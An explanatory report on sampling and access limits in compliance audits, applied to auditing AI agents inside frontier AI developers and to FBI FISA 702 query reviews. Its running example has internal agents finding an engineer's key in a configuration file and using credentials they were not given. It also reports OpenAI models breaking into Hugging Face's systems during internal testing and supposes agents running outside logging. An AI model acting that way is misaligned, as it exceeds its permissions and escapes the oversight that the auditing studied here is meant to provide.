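# Sampling and Access Limits in Compliance Audits, and the Outside Auditing of Frontier AI Developers

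## What is a compliance audit, and what can it conclude?

A compliance audit is an independent examination of whether an organisation has followed the rules that bind it, which may come from a statute, a contract, a licence or the organisation's own published policy. National audit offices examine ministries in this way, and private firms examine companies. The auditor rarely sees everything, because some events leave no record, the organisation may hand over only part of what it has, and there is usually time to read only a fraction of that. The conclusion still covers what the auditor did not see. How much an auditor can conclude from partial evidence is an old question in public finance. It now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, because they use those models heavily inside their own organisations, where almost nobody else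 can look.

The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Compliance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2022), a manual for national audit offices, distinguishes compliance audits from financial and performance audits. A financial auditor asks whether the accounts are free of serious error, and a performance auditor asks whether a programme runs economically, efficiently and effectively. A compliance auditor asks only whether conduct followed the rules, so the result does not by itself show whether a ministry spends money well.

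The manual is based on the *ISSAI 4000 Compliance Audit Standard* (2019) from INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices. The standard assumes three parties: the body being audited, the auditor, and the users who will rely on the report. For an AI developer, the users would be regulators, customers and the public, who normally see the report but not the evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or characterising the properties of a model or of the company that runs it. An audit can involve both. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others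 assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An evaluator can establish that a model is able to steal a password, but finding out whether any copy of it did so last month is a job for an audit.

### Evidence, samples and attestations

The auditor first defines the population, meaning all the records or events the audit should reach a conclusion about. A record or event that breaks the rule is a violation. Examining the whole population is seldom practical, so the auditor takes a sample. In a random sample, each record has a known probability of being selected, which lets the auditor project the result to the population. The auditor can't do this with a judgmental sample, where records are picked for a reason, such as payments that look odd. Finding ten violations among fifty suspicious payments, for example, gives no estimate of the share of violations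 among all payments. INTOSAI accepts both approaches, calling them quantitative and qualitative sampling, and allows auditors to select risky items directly where that suits the audit's purpose.

Audit evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and more evidence does not make up for poor quality. INTOSAI warns that watching people work shows only what they do at that moment, and that they may work differently because someone is watching. It also warns that documents may not be genuine, and that interviews and questionnaires are usually not enough on their own. The completeness and authenticity of records matter throughout. Records are complete if every relevant event has left a record available to the auditor, and authentic if they show what happened and nobody has altered them.

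Some of the evidence in an audit is just the organisation's word. In this report, an attestation is a formal statement by the audited party that something is true, which the auditor has not checked. (Accountants call this a written representation, but they use "attestation engagement" for a job in which someone other than the auditor measures compliance and the auditor then checks the result.) IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work other than audits or reviews of past financial accounts, requires the auditor to ask for a written statement that the organisation has provided all the relevant information it knows of, and to consider whether that statement is reasonable and fits the other evidence. The statement is still weak evidence that the information is complete, because the organisation making it has the most to gain from leaving a record out.

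A scope limitation is anything that kept the auditor from necessary evidence, such as a refused interview, a deleted log, or a building the auditor could not enter. The auditor's report should state any such limitation.

### How sure, and in what words

Auditors offer two levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance is, in INTOSAI's phrase, "high but not absolute", and the auditor expresses it positively by stating that, in their opinion, the activity complies with the rule in all material respects. Limited assurance rests on less work, often just inspecting documents and looking for inconsistent figures. The auditor expresses it negatively by stating that, on the basis of the work done, nothing has come to their attention that causes them to believe the activity breaks the rule.

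The negative form is easy to over-read. It would be literally true coming from an auditor who had opened three files. IAASB guards against this in two ways: the work must be enough to raise the users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount, and the report must summarise what the auditor did and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a fuller engagement would have given. Even the positive form promises less than many readers suppose. Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' name for this, the expectations gap: the public thinks an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors work to a narrower mandate. (They also propose a finer scale of four assurance levels for AI audits.)

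If there are no material problems, the auditor gives an unqualified conclusion, which both standards call "unmodified". Otherwise, the form of the conclusion depends on the type of problem and how widespread it is. A problem is material if it is serious enough to matter to the report's users, and pervasive if it affects the subject broadly rather than only one part of it.

| What went wrong | Material, but confined | Material and pervasive |
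| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor found violations | Qualified: compliant except for the stated matter | Adverse: not compliant |
| The auditor could not get the evidence (scope limitation) | Qualified: compliant except for whatever the missing evidence might show | Disclaimed: no conclusion either way |

The outcome in the bottom row gives organisations an incentive to withhold damaging records. An organisation that does so risks a disclaimer, or the auditor's resignation where the law permits it, but not an adverse conclusion, unless the auditor has found enough evidence elsewhere to support one. A disclaimer is embarrassing, but it may do the organisation much less harm than the records would. The auditor can disclaim only because of a gap they know about, so withholding a record that nobody suspects exists has no consequences for the organisation.

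The phrase "in all material respects" also allows an auditor who judges a handful of violations immaterial to report compliance with a rule that somebody broke. That judgment need not depend on amounts, because INTOSAI lets a violation count as material for its nature or context, however small the sum or the number of violations.

### AI agents at work inside the company

Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it never releases. Definitions differ on whether to include models that are also available outside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts only systems available exclusively within the organisation that developed them, and Meta's definition, cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), is similar. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*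 (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the exclusivity test and looks instead at whether a model does privileged work, meaning AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, or maintaining the company's infrastructure. The wider definition is better for an audit, because the exclusive one would remove a model from the population as soon as it went on sale, even if it kept doing the same work with the same permissions.

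AI agents do much of this work. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. It receives a task, reasons in writing, takes an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or gives up. A transcript is the record of one run, including the instructions, written reasoning, actions and results. An auditor of internal deployment uses transcripts as evidence, roughly as an auditor of spending uses invoices.

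*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) opened with the forecast that AI developers would first use their most advanced systems internally. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, and OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

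Developers and outside evaluators already test models before public release. One reason not to rely on those tests is that the model a company uses internally may be a different version with broader permissions. Kwon and Casper describe how companies often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request and lack the public product's filters. Internal agents can also have permissions that no customer's chatbot gets, such as permission to read the company's private code, launch training runs, or start other agents with little human involvement.

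A check tied to a model's release date can also come after internal use has begun, and it never happens if the company doesn't release the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before their release. Internal systems also change without the fixed versions customers expect, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

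Once a product is public, users, researchers and reporters notice problems with it. Outsiders normally don't see problems that arise in internal use. An exception came in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested internally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, let alone how companies use them. Outsiders therefore have no list of what an auditor would call the population.

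Even if none of this applied, and the test used the same model with the same permissions, it would still be an evaluation. It would show how the model behaved on the test tasks, but a compliance auditor needs to know what happened on the tasks that staff and other agents actually gave it.

### Three kinds of claim, and a running example

Suppose a developer's agents run 10 million sessions a month. A session is one run of one agent, including an agent started by another agent, and each session should leave one transcript. The developer has a rule that no agent may use credentials, such as passwords or access keys, that it was not given. In the month under audit, 100 sessions break the rule, but neither the developer nor the auditor knows this number. In a typical case, an agent repairing a failed job lacks permission to read a database, finds an engineer's access key in a configuration file,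 and uses it.

One hundred in 10 million is 0.001%, or one session in 100,000. Is the developer compliant? That depends on what it has claimed.

It might make a rate claim: at most 1% of sessions break the rule. The 1% is the tolerable rate, the highest share of violations at which the auditor would still call the developer compliant. Here the claim is true by a wide margin, since 1% of 10 million sessions would be 100,000 violations. To support it, an auditor needs a random sample, not a judgmental one, from a complete list of sessions that includes those of the research team's experimental agents. The auditor also needs reviewers who can recognise the misuse of a credential. Of the three claims, this is the easiest to audit. It may also be the least interesting, because it allows up to 100,000 thefts a month, which is unlikely to reassure somebody worried about stolen credentials.

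The absolute claim that no session broke the rule is false, and a single transcript is enough to refute it. Instead of sampling at random, an auditor trying to refute it should therefore look where violations are likely, for example at sessions in which a system first denied an agent access and then let it in. A clean sample cannot prove an absolute claim, because all the violations may be in sessions that nobody read. To prove one, the auditor would have to examine all 10 million sessions with a reviewer that misses nothing, and know that every session was recorded. Alternatively, the auditor could show that the agents were unable to break the rule because no stray credential was within their reach. That requires testing the company's technical controls and showing that they worked everywhere and all month.

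The standard wording can make these two claims hard to tell apart. The company's rule allows no exceptions, but an auditor who finds three of the 100 violations and considers them immaterial may still write that the developer complied in all material respects. A reader could easily think this means that no violations occurred. An auditor who considers any theft of credentials inherently material would qualify the conclusion because of the same three transcripts.

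The developer might instead make a procedure claim, such as that a monitor reviewed every session before the agent's changes took effect. Procedure claims can also cover larger decisions, such as that staff completed every required check before releasing a model. The evidence for the monitoring claim is about the reviews, not the agent's conduct. The auditor needs the list of sessions, the log of reviews, and timestamps showing that each review came before the changes took effect. Since a computer can match 10 million sessions against 10 million reviews, the auditor may not need to sample, although someone should repeat some of the reviews to check that they were meaningful.

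A procedure claim can be true even if all 100 violations occurred. The monitor may have reviewed each of those sessions and passed it because it mistook the engineer's key for one the agent was allowed to use. The two lists would also match if an agent had run outside the logging system, because its sessions would have no transcript or review and so would appear on neither list.

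## How many records must an auditor check?

The number depends mostly on what the auditor wants to conclude. In the running example, 100 of 10 million sessions break the rule on credentials. An auditor needs 299 random transcripts, all of them clean, to support the claim that at most 1% of sessions break the rule, but about 295,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 violations.

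### When the whole sample is clean

Suppose a share p of all records are violations and the auditor draws records at random. Each draw produces a clean record with probability 1 − p, so n draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a sample of 100 is clean about 37% of the time, which is far too often for a clean result to mean much. The auditor therefore chooses a confidence level C, usually 95%, and makes the sample large enough to bring that probability down to 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

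n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

This formula appears in OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), the handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks. Plant-health inspectors use the same arithmetic to look for pests in shipments, and IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard, gives these sample sizes:

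| Violation rate to rule out | Records at 95% confidence | Records at 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The 95% means that if 1% or more of the records are violations, at least 95% of random samples of 299 will contain a violation. The probability that the rate is below 1% after a clean sample also depends on how likely the various rates were before the sample was drawn, so it is not necessarily 95%.

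Accountants call this discovery sampling. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, auditors use it when they expect very few errors and want to know whether a particular error or fraud occurs at all.

For 95% confidence and small p, n is about 3/p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This gives the "rule of three": after n clean records, the highest rate still compatible with the result is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who had begun to report keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or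 12 in 100. The approximation is close even for small samples. With 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

Small samples work if failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether an AI company's staff understand the research that AI does for them. It calculates that if 25% of the work fails, 17 audits per quarter would catch at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 1% fails, the same 17 audits would catch one about 16% of the time.

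The formula doesn't include the size of the population. To rule out a rate of 1%, IPPC's inspectors need 258 units from a lot of 1,000, 294 from a lot of 10,000, and 298 from a lot of 200,000 or more. "We checked 2% of the records" is therefore nearly meaningless on its own. In IPPC's example, an inspector always samples 2% and a tenth of the units are infested. In a lot of 100, the inspector opens two units and has a 19% chance of finding an infested one, but in a lot of 3,000, the inspector opens 60 and the chance is 99.8%.

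### Finding one of a fixed number

If even a few violations matter, as with stolen credentials, the auditor needs to work with the number of violations instead of the rate. Suppose d of the N records are violations and the auditor reads n different records.

The exact probability of a clean sample is the number of ways to choose n records from the N − d clean ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all N (the hypergeometric distribution). That is awkward to solve for n, but there is a good approximation. Any one violation stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the violations escaped independently of each other, all d would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to 1 − C gives:

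n = N(1 − (1 − C)^(1/d))

Nuclear inspectors use this version. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) calculates d from the amount of material that would matter. In its example, a plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. Someone who took that much by emptying whole items would have to empty 75, so d is 75 and the formula gives a sample of 470. The formula is an approximation that errs on the side of checking too many items. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that it gives a sample at most three items larger than the exact formula does in all cases relevant to safeguards.

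An inspector also has to consider that the other side may be trying to hide things. IAEA treats the problem as a game in which the thief chooses where to take material and the inspector chooses sample sizes to minimise the thief's best chance of escape. For the same 12,000 items the answer is 479 instead of 470, so the simple formula is already close to the best defence. It works because the thief can't predict which items the inspector will draw. (An auditor of AI agents has a further problem, since the developer supplies the list of sessions and some may be missing from it.)

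In the running example, N is 10 million and d is 100. A random sample of 1,000 sessions has a probability of 1 − 0.9999^100 of including a violation, which is about 1%. The sample needed for 95% depends heavily on how many violations there are to find:

| Violations among 10 million sessions | Random sessions needed for a 95% chance of drawing one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9,500,000 |
| 10 | about 2,590,000 |
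| 100 | about 295,000 |
| 1,000 | about 29,900 |

Reading the 295,000 transcripts from one month of sessions would take one person about 49,000 hours at ten minutes each, or some 27 years of full-time work.

### Reviewers who miss things

All these numbers depend on reviewers recognising any violation in the transcripts they open. The standard theory leaves this out. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, states that evaluating a sample concerns only whether it contains its proportionate share of the errors, not what the auditor does with them.

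Reviewer sensitivity, s, is the chance that the reviewer recognises a violation in a record that contains one. A random record now leads to a finding only if it contains a violation, with probability p, and the reviewer recognises it, with probability s. So ps takes the place of p:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − ps)

For a violation rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the auditor must check 299 records if the review catches every violation, 373 if its sensitivity is 80%, 598 if it is 50%, and 2,995 if it is 10%. For a fixed number of violations, the auditor divides the sample size by s, so the 295,000 sessions become about 590,000 at a sensitivity of 50%. If the result exceeds N, no sample is large enough. For example, with one violation in the month and a sensitivity of 50%, reading all 10 million transcripts once gives only a 50% chance of finding it.

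*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same formula to transcripts of AI agents taking standard tests. Ruling out a violation rate of 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts if human graders review them, with an assumed sensitivity of 0.8, or about 120 if an automated scanner does, with an assumed sensitivity of 0.5. The paper also assumes no false alarms, which is reasonable if somebody checks every alarm. When violations are very rare, that checking may become most of the work. A random sample of 295,000 sessions from the running example would contain about three violations, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean sessions would add about 2,950 false alarms.

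Sensitivity also depends on how much effort the reviewer puts into each record. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this by planting errors in AI-written drafts and giving them to an AI reviewer that could look up lines in companies' statements. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup per draft, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. At these rates, an auditor who has 900 lookups and only wants to find an error would do better to check more drafts less thoroughly. One lookup on each of 900 drafts is equivalent to reviewing 288 drafts perfectly, while nine on each of 100 drafts is equivalent to reviewing only 100. However, the study had just 25 defective drafts at each level of effort, and a single line was enough to expose an error. Misuse of a credential may become visible only when the reviewer connects a step near the start of a long transcript with another near the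 end.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent. A reviewer who believes that agents may use any key they find in a configuration file will miss every such theft, however large the sample. Medical researchers have a similar problem with trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

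### Violations that come in clusters

If the auditor draws individual sessions at random from the full list, the chance of drawing a violation is the same whether the violations happened throughout the month or all in one night. How they are distributed does matter if the auditor draws sessions in groups, such as all the sessions belonging to one job. Auditors may prefer to draw groups because related transcripts are easier to read together, and IPPC says this kind of sampling is often the most practical of the statistical methods.

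Suppose the 10 million sessions belong to 100,000 jobs of 100 sessions each, and the auditor draws ten jobs and reads all 1,000 of their sessions. If the 100 violations are in 100 different jobs, the chance of finding one is still about 1%. If one agent found the key and shared it with the 99 others on its job, all 100 violations are in that job, and the auditor's chance of drawing it is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%.

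Most cases are less extreme. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than any other records to 1 for identical. With 100 sessions per job and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 1,000 sessions count as only about 92 independent ones. A clean result then limits the rate to roughly 3%, not 0.3%. The auditor seldom knows ρ in advance. IPPC offers a more exact formula for clustered pests but says that the degree of clustering is generally unknown and that its effect is small in most cases. Clustering may well matter more for agents than for pests, because thousands of agents can run on the same model with the same instructions and make the same mistake.

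What the auditor counts as one observation can therefore change the result substantially. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an AI evaluation method for false alarms and found none in 20 components, which puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at 13.9% with 95% confidence. Counting the same results as 54 combinations of component and test condition lowered the limit to 5.4%, but the paper based its formal conclusion on the 20 components. Developers' published results raise the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that one OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, which don't automatically count as independent trials.

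### After the first violation

If the sample does contain violations, the auditor can still put a limit on the rate. With k violations among n records, the exact binomial upper bound is the rate p at which a sample of that size would contain k or fewer violations only 5% of the time (for 95% confidence). The auditor finds it by solving:

sum over i from 0 to k of (n choose i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 1 − C

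When k = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. The OCC tabulates the results so examiners don't have to solve the equation by hand. For a sample of 299 at 95% confidence, the bound is 1% if the sample contains no violations, 1.58% if it contains one, 2.09% if two and 3.48% if five.

The upper bound can be much higher than the rate in the sample. In one of the OCC's examples, examiners test 29 loans against a tolerable rate of 10% and find two with problems. That is 6.9% of the sample, below the tolerable rate, but the upper bound is 20.16%, so they can't conclude that the bank is within the limit.

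They can't conclude that it is over the limit either. For a sample of 299 and a tolerable rate of 1%, it takes seven violations to show at the 95% level that the true rate is higher. With one to six violations, the auditor can neither support nor refute the claim that the rate is at most 1%. This is a serious weakness of discovery sampling, and a reason to use it only for rules that people almost never break. If the true rate were 0.5%, the claim would be true, yet a sample of 299 would contain at least one violation about 78% of the time. In the running example, the true rate is so low that the sample would contain no violations more than 99% of the time.

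Simpler methods for calculating intervals fail when a sample contains no errors, which is a case where auditors need them. The familiar "plus or minus" interval is calculated from the variation within the sample, so it has zero width when there is none. The US National Academies made this point about accounting audits, where samples with few or no errors are common, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) made it about clinical studies.

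Drawing a second sample when the first gives an unwelcome result raises the chance of getting a clean sample by luck. If 1% of all records are noncompliant, a sample of 299 will contain none of them about 5% of the time, but an auditor who draws again after a failed sample will get a clean one almost 10% of the time. The IPPC calls it unacceptable to repeat a sample to get a different answer, and the OCC forbids examiners to change the tolerable rate or the confidence level after selecting the records.

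### Zero found, and zero

A single violation disproves a claim that no violations occur, whatever the sample size, but a sample with no violations only puts an upper limit on the likely violation rate. The OCC therefore tells examiners checking a zero-tolerance rule to choose a very small tolerable rate and to treat it as the rate they want to rule out, not as an acceptable one.

If the auditor only has the budget to check 1,000 transcripts, finding no violations limits the violation rate to about 0.3%, which still allows for 30,000 violations in the running example. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general version for tests in which people try to provoke a model into causing harm. For any cap on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a result of zero is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A published "0%" can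 be even weaker evidence, because without the number of trials and the rounding rule, a reader can't tell whether the count was zero, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* notes.

It is also easy to mistake the upper bound for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate the difference with a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in about 0.15% of patients, and starting from that figure gives a best estimate of 0.022% and a 95% limit of 0.11%. They argue for using such prior knowledge openly, because a deliberately cautious number can do harm later in the calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare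 disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate made the disorder look less likely, giving a 1.8% chance that she had it, compared with 5.3% using their own best estimate of that rate.

They have a point, but it is harder to apply to an AI developer. Internal AI agents have no long public record like the old contrast agent's, and most of the prior knowledge an auditor could use comes from the developer. Winkler and colleagues also show that different supposedly neutral starting assumptions give very different limits when the count is zero. The rule of three is often a poor estimate, but the developer can't lower it by influencing the auditor's assumptions.

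### Records picked for a reason

The methods so far all require random selection. Picking whatever catches the eye from a list isn't random, because the auditor may have preferences without noticing them. The OCC forbids examiners to use its table of bounds with a judgmental sample, meaning one they select using their own judgment. In its example, examiners choose 24 of 100 loans, including all four in the two riskiest groups, and find five with the wrong accounting status, including all four from those groups. They may report that five of the 24 loans were wrong, but they may not conclude that about a fifth of the portfolio is wrong.

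A judgmental sample can be far better for finding violations, though. An inspector looking for worms in timber checks the wet part of the load. For AI transcripts, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests starting with runs that hit errors or limits, and with runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut. Suppose a search of the 10 million sessions finds 5,000 in which a system first refused an agent and then let it in, and these include 60 of the 100 violations. Perfect reviewers who read all 5,000 will find all 60. A random sample would need more than 50 times as many sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

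That auditor has found 60 violations, any one of which refutes the absolute claim, but still doesn't know how common violations are. The rate among the selected sessions is 1.2%, which is 1,200 times the true rate, and the other 40 violations are in sessions the search didn't select. If all 5,000 had been clean, the auditor could not have drawn any statistical conclusion about the remaining 9,995,000. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that auditors choose most of their cases but pick a portion at random to track trends. Auditors need to tally the two sets of results separately, because including the targeted cases would bias the estimated violation rate.

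## How do agencies justify small samples and limited records?

Public auditors rarely check enough records to find a rare violation. They usually justify this by citing the cost, or by saying that they are testing a control (a safeguard such as a required approval) rather than estimating a rate, or that they chose the riskiest cases. Some only warn that their results can't be generalised. Agencies also limit which records an auditor can see, deleting some for privacy and withholding others for secrecy. Whether these are good reasons depends mostly on what people use the audit to claim.

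### Cost, controls and risk

PCAOB's AS 2315 accepts cost as a reason to sample. The auditor weighs the cost and time of examining everything against the harm that a wrong conclusion could do, and must examine everything if that harm is too great. An agency that says only that it could afford to check 50 records therefore hasn't shown that the potential harm is low enough to justify sampling.

GAO (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a typical compromise at the FBI. The Justice Department audits a sample of each field office's national security "assessments", an early form of investigation, about every four years. The FBI relies on staff to report their own violations, and it concedes that this probably undercounts them. GAO criticized the FBI for not assessing whether other tools could find the unreported violations. Any agency that cites cost as a reason for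 limited checks should have to show that it has made such an assessment, because a cheaper method may exist.

Auditing standards seldom prescribe a sample size, so two competent auditors could choose quite different samples for the same control. ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, requires a sample large enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and it lets auditors judge whether to use statistical or other methods. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) likewise lets auditors judge how extensively to test a control, based partly on their initial view of it and how many failures they expect.

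Under the long-standing tables in GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (latest edition 2026), a federal auditor can test a control on 45 randomly chosen items and rely on it if none fails. That result rules out a failure rate of 5% or more with 90% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more with the same confidence would take 230 items. In the running example of 10 million agent sessions a month, a 5% failure rate would mean 500,000 failures.

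This is reasonable in a financial audit because a failed control does not necessarily cause a loss. AS 2315 gives the example of a payment that lacks evidence of the required approval but may still have been properly authorised and recorded. The auditor also tests the amounts directly, so the 45 items are only part of the evidence. But an AI agent that uses a stolen key has already broken the rule, and no second test follows. GAO's manual also discourages auditors from treating a control test as an estimate. Its 2001 edition tells them to consult a statistician before they report a projection of a control sample's failure rate to the whole population.

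Agencies can also justify a small sample by choosing the riskiest cases, which can make it better at finding violations. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, accepts a targeted selection if the auditors have isolated the risk factors and don't need a representative sample. If they do need one, it says that statistical sampling generally gives stronger evidence. Targeting requires auditors to know where the risk is, which is difficult with a new technology or an organisation that nobody has audited before.

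The Yellow Book also requires auditors to explain how they chose a sample that significantly supports their findings, and whether the results can be projected to the population. They must report significant limits on their access too. GAO reports often describe a sample as "nongeneralizable". This warning is accurate and easy to include, but it adds no evidence, and it does little good if the agency or the press then quotes the result as a compliance rate.

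### The square root of the number of sites

Private certifiers have a rule that prescribes how many sites to visit. Under the International Accreditation Forum's *IAF Mandatory Document for the Audit and Certification of a Management System* (2023), known as IAF MD 1, a company with many branches can get a single certificate for, say, its quality management without a visit to every branch. According to IAS (2021), a body that accredits certifiers, the first audit must cover at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. European Accreditation (2023) says that certifiers multiply the square root by 0.6 for later surveillance audits and by 0.8 for recertification. For a company with 100 sites, the formula gives ten site visits in the first audit, six in a surveillance audit and eight at recertification. Each audit also covers the central function.

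The square-root formula isn't designed to achieve a particular probability of detection. If one of 100 sites breaks the rules and the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of visiting the bad one is 10%. With one bad site among 10,000 and 100 visits, it is 1%. If a tenth of the sites are bad, the chance of visiting at least one is about 67% in the smaller company and almost 100% in the larger one. The formula is a compromise on cost, and the strength of the evidence it produces depends on the size of the company and whether the auditor is looking for isolated or widespread violations.

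The best defence of sampling sites is that they all belong to one management system, so the auditor is testing the system and visits branches to see whether it works there. This holds only if the branches are alike. IAS lists differences in culture, language and regulation among the factors for selecting sites, and certifiers must record a justification each time they sample. An AI developer's teams might share one policy on credentials but give their agents very different permissions. An auditor who visited one team would then learn little about the others.

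Whoever decides what counts as a site can also reduce the number of visits the formula requires. European Accreditation's *IAF MD 1, Sampling and audit time calculation* concerns a certifier that merged some of a company's sites before taking the square root. The company had 26 sites with five employees each, which would ordinarily require six visits. Merging them into nine sites would reduce that to three without any change in the company's work.

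### FBI searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This includes their communications with Americans, and FBI staff can search the data for an American's name, email address or phone number. Each search, or "query", must have a foreign intelligence purpose, be reasonably tailored, and be based on specific facts indicating that it is likely to find such intelligence. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) review the queries and report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

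Before 2024, NSD reviewed a sample of FBI field offices, usually 20 to 30, over short periods. PCLOB, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, warns that the resulting rates don't necessarily represent the whole FBI. From December 2023 to May 2024, for example, the reviews found violations in 5.29% of queries. Without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules, the figure would have been 1.61%, so leaving that analyst's office out of the sample would have made the rate much lower.

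The violations were clustered because the FBI's software allowed "batch jobs", in which a user ran many searches with one justification. The DOJ Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that NSD found no significant problems in the first several years after 2008, then a rising number of violations from about 2016. In 2020 and 2021, NSD found batch searches for people arrested during protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, as well as searches for members of Congress. So the samples exposed the problem but couldn't show how large it was. In 2023, the court thought the FBI was improving but still noted that NSD could examine only a fraction of the queries and that serious violations might have gone undetected.

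The FBI's own audit office used samples to test whether new controls had helped, a task samples are well suited to. Its first audit covered 2,159 queries from the year to March 2021 and found that 82% met the legal standard. Before the second audit, the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default and introduced new training and attorney approval for large batches of queries. That audit covered 558 queries, and 96% met the standard. A sample of 558 is large enough to detect a change of that size, though it can't show which measure caused it. It is much too small to rule out a few politically motivated searches.

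In April 2024, Congress required the department to audit, within 180 days, every query that the FBI identifies as a search for an American. The Inspector General called reducing these violations "a clear congressional objective". The cost argument for sampling had also mostly disappeared, because the FBI was making far fewer such searches. The counts below are from DOJ OIG, except the last, which is from Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

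| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

NSD's first year of full review covered about 9,089 queries, a count that includes repeated searches. NSD found 127 violations, so 98.6% of the queries complied. Sixty-eight of these violations failed the legal standard itself: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the user left out a filter or searched too broadly, and 18 because the user lacked sufficient facts. Most of the other 59 lacked the required approval. The 18 searches made without sufficient facts are probably the ones that worry people most, and a random sample of 299 queries would have had only about a 45% chance of including any of them.

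Full review also has drawbacks. Some witnesses told the Inspector General that "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline might be discouraging staff from making lawful searches, although none of those who made searches admitted to any reluctance. NSD and the FBI's internal audit office were also reviewing the same searches, and the internal office's national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. The Inspector General recommended that NSD continue to review every search and suggested that the internal office could check a sample instead. This is a good use of sampling because the sample would not be the only protection.

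The word "every" in the 2024 law applies only to queries that the FBI itself labels as searches for Americans. To check the rest, NSD drew a random sample of 498 queries from May and June 2024 that were labelled as searches for foreigners. It found four violations, two of which were searches for Americans under the wrong label. If this was a simple random sample, the true violation rate could have been as high as about 1.8%, at 95% confidence. In separate reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division, NSD found another 64 mislabelled searches for Americans among 10,667 queries.

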